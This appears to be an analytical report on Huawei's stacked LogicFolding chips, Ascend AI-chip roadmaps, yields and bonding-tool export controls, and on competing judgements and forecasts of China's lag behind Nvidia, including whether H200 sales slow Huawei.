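Huawei's first LogicFolding chip contains less stacked logic than the name implies. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports what Geekerwan found when a laboratory cut one open. The upper die does most of the computing and appears to be made on SMIC's N+3 process. The lower die holds cache (small, fast memory), input and output circuits and clock generators, and appears to be made on the older N+2. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die. Huawei goes further by splitting each major block across both dies, with a core's arithmetic units above and its cache directly below. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output.

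Stacking also doesn't save silicon. Photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of about 121 mm² each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Each is about as large as the single die of the previous generation. Huawei calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one layer. If it used the total area of silicon, density would have fallen by about 23%.

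Huawei's figures also need converting before anyone compares them with TSMC's. It calculates density as two transistors divided by the gate pitch times the height of a standard cell. With the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured for N+3, that gives

2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per mm²

This is almost exactly Huawei's figure of 155 million for the 9030 Pro. Ahmad and Wagner used a different formula and got 113.4 million for the same process. Multiplying Huawei's numbers by 0.74 therefore makes them roughly comparable with the densities usually given for TSMC.

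| Year | Huawei phone chip | Density by Huawei's count (millions per mm²) | Converted density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro, one layer | 155 | 114 |
| 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro, two layers | 238 | 175 |
| 2030 | planned | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 | planned | 400 | 295 |

On the converted scale, the H200's process has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre and Rubin's has 224 million. SemiAnalysis also got 295 million for Huawei's target and considered it equal to TSMC's planned 1.4 nm process, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

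### The plan for 2030 and 2031

Huawei intends to gain experience stacking logic in phone chips before it does so in an Ascend. It plans to release new folded Kirin chips every year, with the fastest core reaching 4 GHz in 2029. The Ascend 990 would follow around 2030 as the first AI chip with LogicFolding.

After the first fold, Huawei plans to raise density by only about 5% a year until 2030, then by 37% in 2031. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will spend the first few years folding more of each chip. Two completely filled layers of N+3 would hold about 310 million transistors per square millimetre by Huawei's count. Two layers of N+4 would hold about 374 million if the process has the dimensions Ahmad and Wagner project. Huawei would probably need a third layer or the still denser N+5 process to reach 400 million. Tingbo He expects chips with three, four or more layers over the next decade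 but does not say when each will arrive.

Even if the chip reached the density of a 1.4 nm process, its transistors would still be of the 5 to 7 nm class, so Epoch AI expects it to cost more, use more power and have a lower yield than a chip made on that process.

### Putting memory on the logic

Stacking could also help with memory bandwidth. HBM sits beside the logic die, so all its data has to cross the die's edge. Doubling the width of a square die quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edge, so larger dies have less bandwidth for each unit of computing power. Memory bonded on top could send data through the whole face of the die, and bandwidth would grow as fast as area.

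Stacking memory on logic could give a chip more memory bandwidth than the H200. The Kirin 9050 Pro has more than 5 million signal connections between its layers, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). If 1% of them carried data from memory at a billion bits per second each, the total would be about 6.3 TB/s, compared with 4.8 TB/s for the H200. The memory would have to supply data that fast and tolerate the heat of the logic beneath it. Huawei would also still need working memory dies, its scarcest component.

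### Heat and power in a large chip

A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds. Spread over 121 mm², 10 watts is about 8 watts per square centimetre. Two stacked 800 mm² layers using 500 watts each would produce 125 watts per square centimetre of footprint, about 15 times as much. The heat from one layer would also have to pass through the other.

Tingbo He argues in her September paper that heat is less of a problem than critics think, because much of a chip's energy goes into moving signals and folding shortens the wires. The strongest result is for the part of the phone chip that runs AI models, which used 66% less power than its predecessor for the same work. Its power per unit of area fell by 73%. Part of the gain comes from using more silicon, because Huawei also gave this part of the chip four large cores instead of one large and two small ones, which let it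 run at a much lower clock speed and voltage.

At full speed, the same unit did 141% more work than its predecessor but produced more heat per unit of area. This result matters more for data centres, where operators want as much work as possible from expensive chips. Folding the signal processor also raised its power density by 24%, because its area shrank more than its power use. Huawei says it fixed this in the 2027 chip.

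Supplying electricity is difficult for the same reason. In the phone chip, power and signals enter through about 80,000 vertical wires that pass through the lower die. With the clearance they need, these wires take up about 8% of the die's usable area. If that area grew in proportion to power density, the wires in the example AI chip would need more space than the entire die. This overstates the problem, because some of the phone's wires carry signals, but Huawei will probably still need a different design. It proposes bringing power in through the back of the chip and putting voltage regulators inside the package.

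Huawei could avoid some of these problems by moving only cache and communication circuits to the second layer, much as it did in the phone. The upper die would then have more room for arithmetic. This design would be easier to cool than two full layers of arithmetic but would add less computing power.

### How many stacks would work

A two-layer chip needs two good dies, so the yields of the two dies multiply. Epoch AI illustrates this with the defect density used earlier, at which 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work but only 12% of 800 mm² dies do. About half of the two-layer phone stacks would work (0.70 × 0.70), but only about 1.4% of the large ones would (0.12 × 0.12).

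That calculation assumes the manufacturer does not test the dies and select good ones before bonding. Doing so would avoid wasting good dies by bonding them to bad ones. The table gives the number of working stacks from every 100 pairs of dies made, before any losses in bonding.

| Size of each die | Dies that work | Working stacks without selection | Working stacks from tested dies |
|---|---|---|---|
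| 137 mm² | 70% | 49 | 70 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12 | 35 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | about 1 | 12 |

Selecting tested dies would therefore multiply the supply of large stacks by about eight. But Huawei bonds whole wafers, which joins each die to whichever one is opposite it, so the pessimistic assumption fits its present method. To select dies, it would have to cut up at least one wafer and place the good dies individually. Tingbo He says machines that place dies are accurate only to about a micrometre, which makes it hard to match the spacing Huawei wants. So Huawei may have to choose between very dense connections and tested dies.

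Huawei can still do much better than 1% by stacking smaller dies. Two 400 mm² dies have the same combined area as one 800 mm² die, so 12% of untested stacks would be free of defects. If Huawei could also switch off one faulty core in each stack, and the cores covered two-thirds of the area, about 30% of stacks would be usable. It could then test the finished stacks and put several good ones side by side in a package.

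For example, four stacks of two 400 mm² dies would contain 3,200 mm² of logic. At the Ascend 950's performance per square millimetre, they would have a TPP of about 32,000, twice the H200's. Stacking makes the package smaller and the wires shorter, but it takes more wafers. At 0.14 defects per cm², SMIC would get about six such chips from each wafer, compared with ten if Huawei laid the eight dies flat and tested them first. If 80% of packages worked, a million stacked chips a year would take about 18,000 wafers a month, or 22% of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2027.

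The bonding may be less of a problem. He's May paper claims a yield of nearly 100% with spare connections. Outsiders have not confirmed that figure, and it presumably excludes defects in the dies. An analyst quoted by IT之家 suspects that the yield of finished packages is still low, because Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive phones. The cost of the extra silicon could also explain that choice.

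### Which bonding tools China can buy

China can still import most of the equipment for a two-layer chip, according to Epoch AI.

| Step | Main suppliers | US or allied export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bond two whole wafers | EV Group | none |
| Bond selected dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | none, but disputed |
| Align wafers and attach temporary carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | none |
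| Inspect the bond | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | none |
| Grind wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | limited |
| Etch holes for vertical wires | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research only |
| Fill the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | yes |

Sources disagree about whether export controls cover the machines Huawei would need to bond tested dies. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University told TechSoda that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control them, and that this is why Huawei chose to bond whole wafers. Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. It also reports that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading supplier, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. This suggests that China can still buy at least some of Besi's machines, though those sales may include other products.

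The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, and the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech are developing bonding equipment. The existing controls would matter more for chips with three or more layers, which may need many more vertical wires.

### Beating the H200 and catching Nvidia

LogicFolding improves China's chances of building a chip far better than the H200 before 2035, but Huawei's roadmap does not depend on it. The unstacked Ascend 980 is supposed to have four times the H200's processing power in 2029. Stacking gives Huawei a second route if packages as large as the 980's prove impractical. If the 960DT's computing power rose in line with the density planned for 2031, a chip with the same footprint would have a TPP of about 41,000, or 2.6 times the H200's. That is just inside the range that McGuire most plausibly meant by "dramatically better".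 Heat or a layer filled mostly with cache could reduce the gain, but Huawei could add more stacks. Even if the first folded Ascend arrived three years late, in 2033, it would come before McGuire's decade ends. But both routes could fail together, because both need better yields from SMIC.

Catching Nvidia is much less likely, because Nvidia will be stacking too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2028 chip, Feynman, to combine two layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process, with over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. That is nearly four times the density expected for Huawei's Ascend 970 that year, and about 1.7 times Huawei's converted target for 2031. Feynman may use an older process for one of its layers, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

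Huawei could make up for less dense layers by using more of them. It would need four layers of N+4 to match two of TSMC's 1.6 nm layers. But if each layer were 400 mm² and had 0.14 defects per cm², only about 11% of untested four-layer stacks would be free of defects. The heat from all four layers would also have to escape through the same footprint.

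## What officials, executives and analysts judge

Public estimates of how far China lags in AI chips range from "nanoseconds" to the 10 to 15 years that ASML's chief executive gives for advanced chip technology. Much of the difference arises because people are answering different questions. Nearly all of them also have an interest in the answer, because they sell chips, buy chips or defend an export policy.

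### The judgements since September 2025

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at least twice that China was "nanoseconds behind". In autumn 2025 he was talking about chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk. In November he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, then softened this to "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Matt Pottinger, who advised the White House on Asia during Trump's first term, quoted the November remark to a House committee on 14 January 2026 and called it a myth (Pottinger 2026, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*).

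As evidence, he cited Chinese AI scientists who had met at Tsinghua University four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba thought there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, because China lacked computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent called production capacity the main bottleneck.

Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, testified at the same hearing that China's AI chips could neither compete nor fill domestic demand (Finer 2026, *Written Statement of Jon Finer*). In June, David Feith, a former national security official under Trump, told senators that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027 (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

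Supporters of H200 sales have said less about the size of the lag. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that sales would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at a consultancy and a critic of the controls, said in *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs* (2025) that the H200 was better than what most Chinese companies could get but would give China no strategic advantage.

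Huawei's executives boast about its systems but also concede its chips' limits. In September 2025 Eric Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144 system, according to zhangxinyue (2025). But he also said Huawei's strategy was to cluster lower-performance chips, Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) reports. A year later he said China's manufacturing processes still held back each Huawei chip, according to Jiemian's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026). At the same session, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm, said the gap with Nvidia was narrowing, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026).

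| Speaker | Date | What they were estimating | Judgement | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nvidia | autumn 2025 | chipmaking | "nanoseconds behind" | wants to sell to China |
| Xu, Huawei | September 2025 | whole systems | 6.7 times Nvidia's NVL144 | sells the systems |
| Huang, Nvidia | November 2025 | AI as a whole | "nanoseconds behind" | wants to sell to China |
| McGuire | December 2025 | best chips, by specification | Nvidia 5 times ahead, 17 times by 2027 | favours strict controls |
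| Triolo | December 2025 | H200 against what Chinese firms can get | H200 better; no figure | consultant; critic of controls |
| Lin, Alibaba | January 2026 | chance of a Chinese company leading AI by 2031 | at most 20% | buys and designs chips |
| Tang, Zhipu AI | January 2026 | gap with the United States | perhaps widening | needs chips |
| Yao, Tencent | January 2026 | main bottleneck | production capacity | buys chips |
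| Sacks, White House | January 2026 | effect of sales on Huawei | slows it; no figure for the lag | defended the sales |
| Pottinger | January 2026 | best chips, by specification | repeats McGuire's figures | wants Congress to stop the sales |
| Finer | January 2026 | quality and output | chips neither compete nor meet demand | served in the administration that tightened controls |
| Feith | June 2026 | specifications and output | 5 to 8 times behind; output 1 to 2% of America's | wants tighter controls |
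| Liao, Huawei | September 2026 | software and ease of use | gap much smaller than two years ago | sells the chips |
| Xu, Huawei | September 2026 | when supply will meet demand | about 2029 worldwide, perhaps later in China | wants suppliers to expand |

### Which disagreements are real

Most of these statements can be true together. Xu's boast about the Atlas 950 even fits McGuire's warning. The full Huawei system has 8,192 chips, while the NVL144 has 72 chips of two dies each. Huawei would use about 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power:

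(8,192 / 72) / 6.7 ≈ 17

By Huawei's own numbers, each Nvidia chip would be about 17 times as powerful as an Ascend 950. This matches McGuire's figure partly by coincidence, because he compared Nvidia's 2027 chip with the stronger 910C. The White House officials who reportedly rated CloudMatrix equal to Nvidia's rack were also comparing systems, so their rating is weak evidence about the chips inside.

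Liao could be right that the gap is narrowing, and Feith that Huawei is falling further behind, because Liao was talking mainly about software and Feith about peak performance. Suppose the share of peak speed that Huawei's chips reach in use is now 60% of the share Nvidia's reach, and better software raises that to 80%. If Nvidia's lead in peak speed grows from 5 times to 17 times over the same period, its lead in use still grows from about 8 times to about 21 times.

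Huang's remark about chipmaking is harder to defend. SMIC's newest process reached phones about five years after TSMC introduced one of similar density, and China has no working production EUV machine. Huang's November remark was about AI as a whole, and Lin and Tang were much gloomier than he was about that too.

People disagree about how many chips Huawei makes, whether selling H200s slows Huawei down, and how soon China can replace foreign lithography machines. The last question matters most for the ten-year estimate.

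The witnesses' views on specifications are less independent than they appear. Pottinger quotes McGuire, and Feith cites McGuire's article for the range of five to eight times and the possible 17, so all three rely on one comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps. All three forecasts became outdated when Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward in September. Feith's output figure comes from the Institute for Progress, whose forecast for Huawei was well below Epoch AI's later estimate.

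McGuire told ChinaTalk in autumn 2025 that Nvidia's lead would reach 26 times in the third quarter of 2027, but in his December article he put it at 17 times. He may have lowered the figure only because he switched the comparison from the 950 to the stronger 910C.

McGuire thinks American policy encourages exaggeration. If Washington allows sales only of chips slightly better than China's best, he argued, a company that wants to sell better chips has a reason to overstate what China can make. Supporters of controls have a reason to understate it, because a large gap suggests that the controls work. Kuo said he had not seen anyone change their mind about controls after Trump approved the H200.

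The most useful judgements are probably those that go against the speaker's interest or draw on information outsiders lack. Xu knows Huawei's order book and its suppliers' plans, and a company trying to win customers gains little by telling them it will be short of chips until 2029 or later. His date is a forecast of volume parity, meaning enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and it doesn't come from the chip roadmap. It also depends on demand, which he may be underestimating. Yao's remark about production capacity supports the claim of a shortage from the customer's side, though Chinese developers who want permission to import chips have a reason to stress it.

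### How earlier forecasts did

Some older forecasts can now be compared with a count by the market researcher IDC. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. IDC counts shipments, so some of these chips may have come from stock. Many also contained foreign parts.

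Two forecasts in the table come from press reports. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei plans to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* forecasts that Huawei will have 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026.

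| Forecast | Made in | Evidence so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 10% of SMIC's N+2 dies work | 2023 | over 100 million Huawei products with Kirin chips since 2023 | too pessimistic |
| SMIC will have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 | 2023 | N+3 arrived in 2025 but is only slightly denser than TSMC's N6 | too optimistic |
| Huawei will make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 (Commerce Department) | June 2025 | over 300,000 shipped in the first half alone | too low, unless it excluded chips with TSMC dies |
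| Huawei will make 250,000–300,000 in 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | September 2025 | 572,000 shipped in the first half | too low as a total |
| Up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026 (Bloomberg's sources) | September 2025 | first-half pace equals 1.1 million chips a year | probably too low |
| Huawei will make 1 million chips in 2026 (McGuire's median) | December 2025 | 572,000 shipped in the first half | roughly on course |
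| Huawei will have 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026 | 2026 | 28% in the first half | probably too high |

The early doubts about 7 nm production were clearly wrong. A wafer holds about 460 dies the size of a Kirin 9020. If only 10% worked, making 100 million working dies would take about 2.2 million wafers, or roughly 60,000 a month for three years. That would use all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026, leaving none for AI chips. Even if some of the products used smaller processors, yields must have been much higher than 10%.

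The Commerce Department's forecast misled people partly because they took a figure for one Ascend model as the total for all Ascends. Bloomberg's report gave a figure of about 300,000 in 2025 for the 910C only. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the report implied about 300,000 Ascends, close enough to the department's forecast of 200,000 to support it. Xu has since said that Huawei delivered more than 1,000 CloudMatrix systems, according to Jiemian. Each system has 384 910Cs, so these alone contain more than 384,000, though Huawei delivered some of the systems in 2026.

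If the 60% forecast covers the whole year, Huawei would need 92% of second-half sales to reach it, assuming the market stayed the same size. The forecast might instead refer to Huawei's share of revenue or its share in December, either of which would be easier to reach.

Forecasts of how many chips China would ship were mostly too low, while the 2023 forecast of SMIC's density was too high. Several predictions about EUV were also years too early, though those concerned ASML. This pattern is plausible because Huawei could raise output with money, stockpiled TSMC dies and foreign memory, none of which makes SMIC's transistors smaller. The pattern gives some reason to expect more H200-class chips in 2028 than the cautious models predict, and to distrust early dates for new processes. But the sample is small, and stockpiled foreign parts cannot raise output for much longer.

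### Huawei's position in the Chinese market

Xu said on 17 September that Ascend had probably passed Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei could collect. IDC's count does not support this for the first half of the year. The table's numbers for the smaller companies are calculated from their market shares.

| Company | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
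| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

Nvidia shipped 19% more chips than Huawei, but its shipments had fallen by 44% in a year while Huawei's had nearly doubled, so Huawei could easily have overtaken it in the third quarter. Xu might also be right about the first half if he was counting computing power. Nvidia's shipments did not include officially exported H200s, which were first delivered in August. If the chips were all H20s, which have about a sixth of the H200's processing power, they were equivalent to about 113,000 H200s. Huawei's were equivalent to roughly 290,000 to 435,000, depending on how many were 950s. Nvidia would do better in a comparison of inference, because the H20 has strong memory bandwidth. IDC may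 also have counted Nvidia chips more powerful than the H20.

Chinese designers together may already have most of China's AI chip market. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that their share had passed half, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. In June Huang said Nvidia had held about 95% of the market before the export controls and called its Chinese competitors "giants", according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Their sales in China fit that description, but don't show whether their chips match the H200.

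Huawei picked up only part of the sales Nvidia lost. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 from the first half of 2025, and Huawei's rose by no more than about 270,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments, so smaller companies gained too.

### The case that H200 sales slow Huawei

Sacks and Huang supported H200 sales partly because they expected them to hold back Chinese competitors. They argued that a company that bought H200s might not buy Huawei's Ascend chips, leaving Huawei and its suppliers with less money to invest. The buyer's engineers would also keep writing software for CUDA, so Huawei would get fewer bug reports and fewer programs tuned for its chips. The US government would meanwhile take 25% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales, as Wang and Delach note, and keep newer chips out of China.

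Chinese opponents of the H200 largely agree with Sacks about what the sales would do, and wanted Beijing to reject the chips for that reason. According to Wang and Delach, the state newspaper Economic Daily stressed that domestic AI chips were already on official procurement lists, and an interview in People's Daily warned that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in customers.

Pottinger and Finer think Beijing will protect its chip industry whatever Washington does. Finer said he knew of no evidence that China would slow its efforts if it got better American chips. Pottinger pointed to a new Chinese subsidy package of nearly $70 billion. He also quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Feith added that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable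 American export controls. His examples show that Beijing wants its own industries even without controls, but they don't show whether controls affect how hard it tries.

Some people also argue that China is so short of chips that both imported and domestic ones can sell out. In that case, H200 sales would not take orders from Huawei or slow it much.

### What happened in 2026

Beijing began protecting the market before Trump approved the H200. In September 2025 the Financial Times said Beijing had ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. In early 2026 Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance but considered requiring buyers to buy a quota of domestic chips with every order. Tom's Hardware cites a later report that Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia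 chips only in their overseas operations, while American rules required them to use the H200s in China. Companies could not comply with both, and the chips got stuck at customs.

The H200 sales to China that followed brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at first, according to ServerNews. In the quarter that ended in October they brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of the $107.6 billion total given in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

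The best evidence of Beijing's priorities is that it kept about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong while Chinese developers complained about shortages and Huawei told customers it could not meet demand. Together, those chips have more processing power than all the Ascends Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

Pottinger and Finer were therefore right that access to American chips would not make Beijing give up on Chinese ones. But Beijing's refusal also gives Sacks some support, because Beijing had less reason to turn down so much computing power if it thought imports would not hurt Huawei. It had other reasons too, including fear of backdoors and of another sudden change in American policy. Feith suggests that some buyers may have been waiting for Blackwell chips, or already getting better chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. Too few H200s reached Chinese customers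 to test whether large sales would slow Huawei.

The argument about unmet demand depends on how many H200s are exported to China. If Chinese developers wanted three million H100-equivalents in 2026 and domestic companies made about 1.3 million, China could have imported 1.7 million H200s before any domestic chip went unsold. The 400,000 that Beijing authorised would have filled less than a quarter of that gap. Three million H200s, as in McGuire's scenario for open exports, would have exceeded it and left Chinese chipmakers competing for buyers.

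Imports could still hurt Huawei during a shortage by lowering prices. More H200s would probably have made it harder for Huawei and its competitors to raise prices as sharply as they did in 2026. Huawei would have sold just as many chips but had less profit to spend on new ones.

Revenue figures suggest that supply is the main limit on Chinese chipmakers. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, reports that Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. That growth came from a tiny base, and Nvidia earned 13 times that amount from H200s in China in a single quarter. Cambricon's revenue had already risen about 4,300% year on year in the first half of 2025, before Trump approved the H200, according to Fortune (2025). Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, although few H200s had arrived to compete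 with its chips.

The effect on developers could be more lasting, because a team with enough H200s has little reason to rewrite its software for Ascend, even if Huawei sells every chip it makes. Liao says the software barrier fell sharply over the 18 months to September 2026, when official imports of strong Nvidia chips were scarce. That fits Sacks's argument, but Liao credits changes in how leading labs write software, and DeepSeek had its own reasons to support Ascend. Chinese developers also had plenty of other Nvidia hardware. Feith cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. Withholding H200s therefore pushes fewer developers towards Ascend than the official sales figures suggest.

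H200 sales probably had little effect on when Huawei will match the chip. Huawei had already scheduled the 960 for 2027 when Trump approved the sales, and it brought the launch forward in a year when few H200s arrived. Large sales could affect later chips more, by reducing the profits and developer support Huawei needs to improve them. But if Xu is right that Chinese supply will not meet demand until after 2029, the H200 will be old by the time it could take many orders from Huawei. Huawei plans to be selling the Ascend 980 by then, with four times the H200's processing power, so American companies would have to sell China something closer to Blackwell to compete.
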